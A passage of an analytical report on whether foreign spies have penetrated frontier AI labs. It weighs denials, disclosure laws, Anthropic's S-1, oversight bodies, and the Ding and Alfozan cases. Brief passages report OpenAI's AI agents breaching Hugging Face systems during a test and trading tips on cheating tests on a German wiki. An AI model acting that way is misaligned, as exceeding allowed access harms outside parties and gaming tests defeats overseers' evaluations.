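Suppose a news story claims that foreign spies have penetrated two AI labs, and the claim is true of lab A but not of lab B. The spy at lab A is a researcher who mostly passes on what he hears in meetings, so he leaves no trail of strange downloads. Both labs' security teams read the story, search their records and find nothing. Both companies tell the reporter that they take security seriously.

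Suppose lab A does find something, such as messages between the researcher and a man at a consulate. Its lawyers will want it to stay quiet, because the researcher could sue over a public accusation that the company can't prove. If the lab calls the FBI, the investigators will probably ask for silence too, so that he doesn't wipe his phone or fly home. They may even want him to keep his job for a while, because a spy who doesn't know he's being watched can lead them to his handlers. The FBI watched a ring of Russian agents in the United States for about a decade before arresting ten of them in 2010.

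An intelligence agency may also know about the researcher because it reads the foreign service's messages or has its own agent there. Publishing the case could end that access or get the agent killed. The agency may therefore give the lab only a name, or not warn it at all.

Most spy cases become public when prosecutors bring charges, but they may have no charges to bring against a researcher suspected of leaking an AI lab's work abroad. They would have to prove, for example, that he took a trade secret or secretly acted for a foreign government, and telling a friend abroad which experiments failed may be neither. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it, so the case may be weak if the lab was careless. Even with good evidence, prosecutors sometimes drop charges because a trial would reveal classified material. The researcher then resigns or loses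 his visa, and outsiders can't distinguish his departure from any other.

There are no arrests at lab B, and the FBI declines to comment, as it usually does whether or not it is investigating. The person who made the false claim never has to withdraw it. Three years later, the public record for each lab contains only a claim and a bland reply.

US officials sometimes accuse China in public. When they complained about distillation in September 2026, they named DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, KEYT reports. The need to protect sources therefore explains their silence about spies in particular labs better than a wish not to offend Beijing does. Labs can find evidence of distillation in their own customer records, and publishing it doesn't expose any agent abroad.

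### What a denial covers

A company can answer a claim truthfully without refuting it. "We have no indication of access" reports the result of a search, so its value as evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect access that had occurred. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a lab's weights, and a 90% chance that the lab's records would reveal such a theft. An honest "no indication" should then lower the listener's estimate to about 9%. But if a spy had picked up training methods in conversation, the chance that the records would reveal it might be only 5%. The same honest answer would then lower a 50% estimate only to about 49%.

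Even a skilled company may not find out how it was hacked. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a key they had stolen from Microsoft to read US officials' email. Microsoft learned of this because the State Department noticed odd activity in its mailboxes. The company first suggested that the key had leaked through a file its systems saved after a crash, but later said it had not found the key in any such file. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

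Many denials cover less than they seem to. "No customer data was affected" doesn't cover the company's own secrets, such as the internal details a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023. "Core systems" can exclude contractors' machines and employees' phones. "At this time", which OpenAI used in its statement about the recording device, allows for later findings.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a more precise denial. An access path to some of Anthropic's models, including one of its most capable, had been open. Anthropic closed it on the day it found out, and said that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. These statements are specific enough that a later discovery could prove them wrong. They cover only that incident, though, and the path had been open for several weeks before Anthropic noticed.

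A lab may also answer that it meets its own security standard, but that standard may not cover foreign spies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's standard for protecting model weights covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and the less targeted kinds of state hacking. It excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so a lab could have fully met such a standard while one of its engineers worked for a foreign state. When Anthropic adopted the standard for a model in May 2025, it described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

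No company can prove that it employs no spies. It would have to check every employee, contractor, supplier and device, and even then it would find no trace of a spy who had not yet done anything. A company can refute a specific story, for instance by showing that the supposedly stolen file never existed. The sweeping claims about the labs have no such details, so even a lab with no spies could not disprove them. People can therefore repeat these claims without being proven wrong, but that does not make the claims more likely to be true.

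### When a lab has to report a theft

Most disclosure rules are meant to protect investors, customers or physical safety. A foreign intelligence service can steal a great deal from a lab without visibly harming any of these.

The rule most likely to make a theft public comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It took effect in December 2023, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*. A listed company must publish the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must not unreasonably delay that decision, but an investigation can still take weeks.

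The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material, but the leak of one training method might not be. The rule also covers only incidents on or through a company's information systems. That excludes a researcher telling a handler what he remembers from a meeting, and probably a recorder hidden in a conference room. Companies without listed shares are exempt, so the rule has applied to Anthropic only since it listed in November 2026, though it has applied to Google's parent, Alphabet, from the start.

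The attorney general can delay publication by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases 60 more. Anything longer needs an order from the SEC. In April 2024 AT&T learned that hackers had taken call records of nearly all its mobile customers, and it announced the theft in July, after the Justice Department had twice allowed a delay. This exception can therefore explain a few months of silence about a known material theft, but it can't explain years of silence unless the SEC agrees to the delay.

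Many companies want to weaken or abolish the rule. Five banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to rescind it, according to LexBlog. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) pressed for changes to the SEC's cyber rules the following spring. SEC chair Paul Atkins had invited comments on company disclosure in general and wrote that he wanted to avoid "compelling the disclosure of immaterial information" (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

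Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), access to model weights or theft of them counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If a foreign service copies a model and quietly studies it, the lab has nothing to report under this definition.

When an incident does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or less if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can also report incidents. Plural Policy notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. From 2027 the office has to publish an annual summary, which might show that an incident had occurred but won't name the developer.

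In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition without the injury condition, so that any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights out of the company would count. That definition would still leave out the theft of training methods and cases where an intruder reached the weights but didn't copy them.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to report the theft of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so theft that causes no injury will probably go unreported in New York as well. Developers will have 72 hours to report, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

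The European Union's AI Act covers American labs that offer their models in Europe. Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines these incidents by the harm they cause, such as harm to people's health or critical infrastructure. A code of practice, which labs can sign to help show that they comply, is more explicit about theft. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model, such as the exfiltration (copying out) of its weights.

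The public may learn nothing from such a report. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over a wiki. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

The table applies these rules to events that a listed lab has already noticed. It leaves out New York, whose act is not yet in force.

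| What happened | SEC | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state copied the weights and nobody was hurt | Public report if material, perhaps after a delay | No report | Report to the AI Office |
| A state's hackers read staff email for a year | Public report if material | No report | Possibly a report, if the breach is serious and connected with a model |
| A recruited researcher described training methods from memory | Probably no report | No report | Probably no report |
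| The lab turned away an applicant who was a spy | No report | No report | No report |

Only the SEC's rule leads to a public report that names the company. None of the rules applies to a theft the lab hasn't discovered.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must describe its business risks in a filing called an S-1. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages are about risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

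In its warning about job seekers with false identities, Anthropic writes that it has "been and expect that we will continue to be targeted", as Constantin quotes it. Investors therefore learn that such people have already applied, but not how many, who sent them or whether any got a job. The warning about pressure on staff is only about the future, so any large AI lab could honestly write the same, whether or not a foreign service had ever approached its employees.

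The State of AI describes risk factors as legal statements that managers make "under liability". Companies therefore have a reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of, since shareholders may sue over a missing warning but are unlikely to sue over an unnecessary one. As a result, warnings in such filings have a high false-alarm rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, calls S-1s "mostly repetitious boilerplate" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), but adds that the important parts still matter.

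The same liability makes it risky to hide a known breach. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Managers who knew a state had stolen their best model's weights would take a serious legal risk by leaving this out of an S-1. An S-1 that mentions no such theft is therefore good evidence that the managers don't know of one. It is much weaker evidence that no theft occurred, and even weaker evidence that there were no small leaks, since the managers might know of these but consider them immaterial.

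Anthropic also warns that it could lose track of parts of its own operations as its model, Claude, does more of its software engineering, and that a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. This warning is about the company's models, not spies, but a company that understands its own code less well will probably also be slower to notice an intruder.

### Who could check

Outside evaluators now work inside some labs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups in November. These evaluators might notice weak security or hear about an incident, but their main job is to study the models and how the labs manage them. They can't obtain an employee's bank records or ask a foreign source which employees a spy agency is paying.

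The lab also decides how much outside investigators see. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents breached parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine what had happened. According to Nolan, they had a few days on site, and their review covered roughly the week of the breach. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought these terms made an independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups need to stay on good terms with a lab to keep their access. A lab would probably restrict a search for spies even more, because the search would involve employees' private lives and perhaps classified intelligence.

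The House and Senate intelligence committees can question officials and executives behind closed doors, and intelligence agencies must keep them informed of significant intelligence activities. But the committees can learn only what the agencies and labs know. Members also can't repeat classified information in public, so a senator who "can't discuss" a lab may have heard something alarming, something reassuring or nothing.

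Labs don't always answer Congress. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, and promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. They did, so lab executives may have to answer such questions under oath in 2027, though they can't testify about spies they haven't found.

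The FBI is much better equipped. With a court's approval, it can search homes and intercept messages, and it can compare what it finds with reports from the intelligence agencies. But it has to know where to look, and nobody has clearly given it the job of guarding the labs. Defense One reports that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology. Feith argued in his testimony that China's spies have every reason to follow innovation into private companies, and that American agencies must do the same.

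### The dispute over FBI staffing

The FBI may also lack the people for this work. In October 2026, five unnamed sources said its counterintelligence service was understaffed, but the bureau called their account false.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute either, but an agent can easily see whether the next desk is empty, whereas a researcher at a lab can't see whether a colleague is a spy. Five insiders are therefore more credible on staffing than five researchers would be on penetration. Still, the insiders may have relied on one memo or shared a grievance against the bureau's leaders. The FBI has the exact figures, but it also has good reasons not to publish them and a motive to look strong. The word "false" is also vague, since it could mean that the service is fully staffed or that one number in the account was wrong.

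Other reporting makes some loss of counterintelligence capacity more likely. Marcus reports in *‘Patel needs to wake up’* that the Trump administration had moved thousands of agents to immigration cases, and that former senior agents said this left the country vulnerable to espionage. These former agents don't have to defend the bureau's current leaders, but they may be attached to the way they used to do things. It is unclear from the article how many of the reassigned agents had been hunting spies. Defense One (2025) reported on expected cuts at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates counterintelligence across the government and had tracked Chinese efforts to recruit scientists. The Bulwark, covering a related dispute over who should run counterintelligence, quotes a spokesperson who said the aim was to use all the government's tools and not to degrade any.

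If the five people are right, the FBI would be slower to find any spies in the labs, so the lack of arrests would be weaker evidence that there are none. Their account would still not be direct evidence for or against spies being there.

### How much silence should count

A lack of public confirmation is evidence against a claim only to the extent that a real penetration would have become public. Someone would have to detect it, and the news would then have to come out.

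Suppose a foreign service has had an insider at a particular lab for three years. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the lab or the government has noticed, and a 40% chance that a detected case has become public. There is then a 20% chance that the public has heard about it and an 80% chance of silence. If there is no insider, silence is certain. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 0.8, and a listener who started out 50% sure there was an insider should go down to about 44%. If a shortage of investigators halved the chance of detection, the ratio would be 0.9 and the estimate would fall only to about 47%.

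Silence is much stronger evidence against events that are hard to hide. If a state had destroyed a lab's largest data center, there might be a 95% chance that the news would come out within a week. A week of silence would then lower the probability that such a claim is true from 50% to about 5%.

Public silence also counts for more against sweeping claims. If all of four labs have an insider, and each case independently has a 20% chance of having become public, the chance that none has is about 41%. Silence about all four should therefore lower a 50% estimate that they all have insiders to about 29%, compared with 44% for a claim about a single lab. The cases might not surface independently, since one defector could expose several spies, and both the 41% and the 29% would then be somewhat higher. A single confirmed case would end the silence but show only that one lab had an insider.

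Two or three years without an arrest at an AI lab is too short a time to rule out a well-placed insider. Ames spied on the CIA for about nine years before his arrest in 1994, even though the agency employed professional spy-catchers.

The wiki incident shows that labs can't always keep secrets. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German site to trade tips on cheating on tests. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, although OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

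This is a reason to think some real penetrations would become public too. But the agents had made more than 15,000 edits on a public website, and about half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Independent researchers could study these traces without the company's help, and a competent spy would leave no such traces. We also can't use the incident to estimate what share of hidden incidents becomes public, because nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden.

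Readers should count the lack of announced thefts as evidence only once, as they should with weak security. Someone who started with a low estimate because no lab has announced a theft of its weights should barely lower it after another month without an announcement.

The lack of an official answer is usually not a sign of a cover-up, because a false claim is at least as likely to meet with silence as a true one. The exception is a lab that normally refutes false stories in detail. If it answers nine rumours with evidence and says only "no comment" to the tenth, the tenth is more likely to be true.

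## What known cases and China's AI progress show

Three cases at leading American AI companies are public in enough detail to examine. A hacker copied staff discussions at OpenAI in 2023, an engineer took thousands of pages of documents from Google in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI found a recording device in one of its conference rooms in 2026. Nobody has proved that a foreign state was behind any of them.

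### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a July 2024 New York Times article reprinted by The Star, the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore took algorithmic secrets, or at least conversations about them, but not model weights. The article relied on two unnamed people, but OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident, so only the details still depend on them.

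OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was acting alone, with "no known ties" to a foreign government. OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

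The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they reached their view without help from the agency best equipped to check it. State hackers can pass for lone amateurs, and "no known ties" means only that OpenAI knew of none. The breach was similar in scale to level 3 (a single limited breach), but no public evidence connects it to a state.

The case also shows how long a breach can stay secret. OpenAI's executives told the company's hundreds of employees about the break-in, but the news still took about 15 months to reach the public. The lack of public reports in 2023 therefore didn't mean that nobody had broken into OpenAI.

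Some of the insider claims of 2024 probably stem from this breach. News of it made some employees afraid that a country such as China could steal the company's technology, and according to The Star, Aschenbrenner wrote his memo to the board after the breach. The breach gave these employees good reason to think that an intruder could get in. But several worried insiders may have had the same incident in mind, and it involved no known spy.

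### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centers. He began taking documents three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. In about a year he moved 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. They described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models, and prosecutors said they included chip blueprints.

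In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice said he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People’s Republic of China". On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

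Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from the start to make his own company, Zhisuan, succeed by working with the Chinese government. The judge's main difficulty was that Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and later. Ding downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he may well have had such plans, but in the judge's view prosecutors had not told the jury that this download was itself a theft.

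The espionage charges therefore failed partly because of how prosecutors had argued them, but the judge also found little evidence of a state connection. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". No trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government. Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that the judge called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence.

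Even the original verdict would not have shown that Google had a recruited or planted insider (level 4). The prosecutors' own theory was that Ding stole designs for a business he hoped to do with the Chinese state, and an engineer who does that is not yet working for the state.

The ruling doesn't prove that Google's designs never reached the Chinese government, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A forecaster can reasonably give some probability to things no prosecutor could prove. But someone who raised their estimate in January because a jury had found economic espionage should have lowered it after the August ruling.

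Ding is now appealing his conviction for theft, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, writes that the theft was "apparently to benefit Chinese firms". The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so the sanctions don't establish the link to Beijing that the judge found missing.

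The case is better evidence about Google's security. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding kept copying for about a year, and Google closed in on him only in December 2023. A trained spy in the same job could presumably have taken at least as much. But Google did catch him, and it has had three years to fix the weaknesses he exploited.

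### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

No court has convicted Alfozan of anything, and the foreign connection that prosecutors describe is to Saudi Arabia, not China.

OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, a company team that looks for hidden surveillance equipment found a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Someone had covered it with toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI determined that the recorder was installed on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

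The FBI has several reasons for thinking that Alfozan put the device there. Tucker reports that cameras showed him nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which filmed him on 5 October coming in and checking behind the television. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room containing his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, adds that he had allegedly used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders. If all this is accurate, it is strong evidence that he planted the device, but it gives very little indication of whom he planted it for.

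OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and a way of transferring data meant to evade monitoring. But the FBI's photograph shows the brand name of Seeed Studio, a company that sells small circuit boards to hobbyists, and the board reportedly costs about $14. The device could still be sophisticated, because a skilled engineer can put good software on a cheap board. OpenAI had an incentive to call it sophisticated, though, since that makes the lapse easier to excuse and the discovery more impressive.

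The price doesn't tell us much about whether a state was involved either. An intelligence service might prefer a part that anyone can buy, because nobody can trace it to a government. The alleged questions to a chatbot and the unattended bag point more clearly to someone without training. That makes a professional spy less likely, but it is only weak evidence against a recruited employee, who may be just as clumsy.

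#### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* quotes one message as "Saudi needs you more then the US!" Alfozan reportedly answered "100", which suggests agreement, but said he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. Their last known exchange was on 5 October, the day he allegedly went back to the conference room.

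These messages fit an engineer who was spying for the Saudi government, but they fit one with a job offer at least as well, and many AI researchers have job offers. A man who planned to move to a Saudi company might also steal secrets to make himself more valuable there, without anyone asking him to.

The family's travel plans can also be interpreted in more than one way. Alfozan had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and the FBI arrested him three days before the flight. His lawyers said he had bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with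 a dream’*, reports that his lawyer made a similar argument.

After the arrest, his wife and baby son left the country on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that they flew to Saudi Arabia, while The Jerusalem Post reports that they flew to Qatar.) The defence said that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and had used no military money. If so, he did what one would expect of a relative who had just heard of the arrest.

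The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay all of Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. The magistrate judge said this "seems like a blank check" and refused bail in October because he might flee. A judge released him on bond in November, according to a later Jerusalem Post article, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The offer is weak evidence that the Saudi government was protecting an agent, because Saudi consulates have also paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes. In Oregon, a student charged over a fatal hit-and-run got $100,000 from the consulate, then cut off his monitoring device and disappeared in 2017, so the offer to Alfozan was a good reason to worry that he would flee.

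#### What he is charged with, and what may follow

Alfozan faces only one charge, intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Officials have spoken as if the case were larger. In the US Department of Justice announcement, the director of national intelligence promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and the FBI's director called such work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Neither said that Saudi Arabia had directed Alfozan.

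In late October the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was considering charges of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of that report, a law enforcement official said investigators were examining whether he had gathered information to offer to the Saudi government, even without being recruited. The investigation might not lead to further charges, and his lawyer said he had heard of none.

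If Alfozan meant to make an unsolicited offer and never got the chance, no state had yet penetrated OpenAI, though one might have soon afterward. Whoever he acted for, he may have obtained very little. The recorder was in place for about two days, and OpenAI removed it before he allegedly came back for it. It may have transmitted recordings before then, but neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak when Forlini wrote.

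OpenAI handled this incident very differently from the one in 2023. It found the device quickly, called the FBI and publicly confirmed the case as soon as the court unsealed it. But Alfozan could still walk into the room on 5 October, after OpenAI had discovered the device. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. His access may also have suited the investigators, since it gave them film of him behind the television.

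### The reports about Nvidia

In November 2026, unnamed officials alleged in news reports that a woman close to the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, was involved in Chinese spying. Nobody has charged her with a crime, and Beijing has denied the allegation.

Outsiders can't check what the officials know. Beijing's denial doesn't help settle the question, because Beijing would deny a true allegation as readily as a false one. Even if the reports were accurate, they wouldn't show that spies had penetrated OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because Nvidia is a chip company and not a frontier lab.

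### If China had the weights

None of these cases involves the theft of model weights, the most serious thing insiders have alleged. But insiders said by early 2024 that states were *regularly* stealing the weights of leading models, and theft that frequent might show up in the products Chinese companies sell.

If Chinese companies had been receiving the weights of American models, they could have offered equally good models within weeks, but they haven't. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese companies took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and their best models are still some months behind.

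Shared mistakes can also reveal that a model was copied. In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Users noticed that it could read characters from ancient Chinese bamboo slips, and that it made the same mistakes as a model from Tsinghua University and a Beijing company. The Chinese developers had scanned and labelled the slips themselves and had not published the data. The two students apologised, and the team withdrew its model.

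Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so an American lab can compare them directly with its own. No American lab has publicly reported a match. This is some evidence against theft, but further training can make copied weights harder to recognize, and a lab that found a match might not report it because that would mean admitting its weights had been stolen.

No one has publicly pointed to a Chinese model that copied an American one before the American model was released. Such a copy would be much stronger evidence of spying than a copy of a released model, which paying customers might have made.

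This evidence weakens the claim that China steals weights and puts them into products much more than the claim that a Chinese agency steals them and keeps them. An agency might want to study a model's weaknesses or use it for hacking, and releasing the model would expose the theft. Chinese companies might also distrust a stolen model, or lack the chips to offer it to millions of users. The lab security official who ruled out theft because no similar model had appeared in China made a reasonable argument, but it applies only to stolen models that someone had released.

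As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that China has stolen the weights of a leading model. Suppose also that half of such thefts would lead to a public product, and that in 90% of those cases someone would by now have recognised and announced the copy. The lack of an announcement should then lower the listener's estimate to about 19%. If only one theft in ten would lead to a product, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

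Stolen weights also lose their value quickly. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful if somebody else owned the company's latest model. Models from that time are now far behind those anyone can download for free, so a theft in 2024 could have left almost no trace in 2026 products.

### How Chinese companies could keep up without spies

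The same seven-month lag doesn't prove that Chinese companies are getting American secrets. Some people argue that it does, because seven months is short for companies that have trouble buying the best chips. Stolen methods would help, but Chinese companies have several other ways to keep up.

American officials complain most about distillation, as the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA did in their September 2026 advisory. The White House had made a similar accusation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

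Distillation would also help to explain why Chinese models lag behind American releases. A company can't question a model as a customer until the model is on sale, and then it needs time to collect answers and train on them. A spy could take a model months before its release.

However, the advisory is weak evidence that weights haven't been stolen. The agencies can publicise distillation without exposing a source, but they might have to keep a theft secret. A Chinese company could also both distil a model and receive stolen secrets.

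Published research explains another part of the progress. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and Meta and others have released model weights. Chinese companies have also developed their own methods. DeepSeek, for example, has published ways of saving memory and computing power that engineers elsewhere have since adopted.

It is hard to infer theft from how quickly a lab matches a rival, as the case of DeepSeek's R1 model shows. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, and hid most of this reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned at length. Google had shown its own reasoning model even sooner, in December 2024, and hardly anyone suspected espionage. DeepSeek also published its method, and a group at Berkeley quickly reproduced the central idea on a number puzzle for about $30.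 Once OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, several teams could apparently work out how to build one.

The comparison with Google isn't perfect, because researchers move between OpenAI and Google and take what they know with them. Some also move to China. Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Such hiring is legal, and employees can use what they learned at an American lab without revealing any secrets. Revealing secrets would break their contracts, but it isn't penetration unless a state arranged it.

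Chinese companies depend less on such people than one might think. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. The Star reports that, by some measures, China already produced almost half of the world's top AI researchers in 2024.

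Chinese companies may also have more chips than export controls allow. The Next Web mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in an investigation into chip smuggling, and that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Smuggled chips would help a Chinese company catch up without any secrets from a lab.

A Chinese lag of several months has so many possible explanations that it is likely whether or not anyone has stolen anything. Suppose the chance of such a lag were 60% if China was receiving the labs' training methods and 50% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and someone who started out thinking the theft 50% likely should move to about 55%. Someone who thinks stolen methods would have closed the gap by now could reasonably choose numbers that lower the estimate slightly. Nobody knows how fast Chinese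 companies would have progressed without theft, so neither side can settle the question by pointing to the size of the lag.

### Which claims the cases support

The table includes the 2024 phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, which the company blocked.

| Case | What is well established | What remains unproved | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI breach, 2023 | A hacker copied details from staff discussions | Any link to a state | 3, if a state was behind it |
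| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | Someone sent malware, and filters stopped it at work addresses | Which state, if any, gave the orders | 2, if a state was behind it |
| Ding at Google | A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets; he is appealing | That he meant to benefit the Chinese government | None so far |
| Alfozan at OpenAI | OpenAI found a hidden recorder | That he planted it, and for whom | 4, if he worked for Saudi Arabia |
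| Nvidia reports | Unnamed officials made an allegation | The allegation itself | None, as Nvidia is not a frontier lab |
| Distillation | US agencies and labs have accused Chinese companies | How much it helped them | None, as it needs no covert access |

The known cases most support people who said the labs' security was weak. Ding took 14,000 pages using a notes application, and a hacker read OpenAI's technical discussions. These cases make two claims look more credible: Aschenbrenner's warning that OpenAI could not keep out foreign spies, and Horowitz's view that Google and OpenAI can't keep secrets. They don't support Horowitz's emphasis on Chinese staff. Crude thefts are the easiest to detect, so more sophisticated ones may be missing from the record.

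The claim by Karp and the witnesses in Congress that foreign states target the labs (level 1) also has decent support. The phishing campaign fits it, though there is no firm proof of who ordered the campaign.

The claims about insiders (level 4) have much less support. The former CIA official who spoke of the "tip of the iceberg" was generalising from Alfozan's case, but no court has found that Alfozan worked for a state. A jury did find that a Twitter employee had acted for Saudi Arabia. If Alfozan were convicted as a Saudi agent, that would show that a foreign state had placed or recruited someone at a frontier lab. It should also somewhat raise estimates for other states and other labs, but it would not confirm that China had done the same.

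It also wouldn't prove Steinman right, because he said in May 2025 that several intelligence agencies had completely penetrated OpenAI, and Alfozan didn't start working there until July.

None of the public cases directly supports claims of lasting access (level 5) or stolen weights (level 6). The Gladstone report's claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab also goes far beyond these cases. Ding's is the only one in which prosecutors tried to prove in court that secrets from a leading AI company were meant to benefit the Chinese state, and the judge found that they had failed.

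## How earlier claims of hidden compromise turned out

Other technology companies have faced claims similar to those about the AI labs, and the outcome is now clearer in some cases. Courts or governments have confirmed two of the five claims below.

### Chips on Supermicro's server boards

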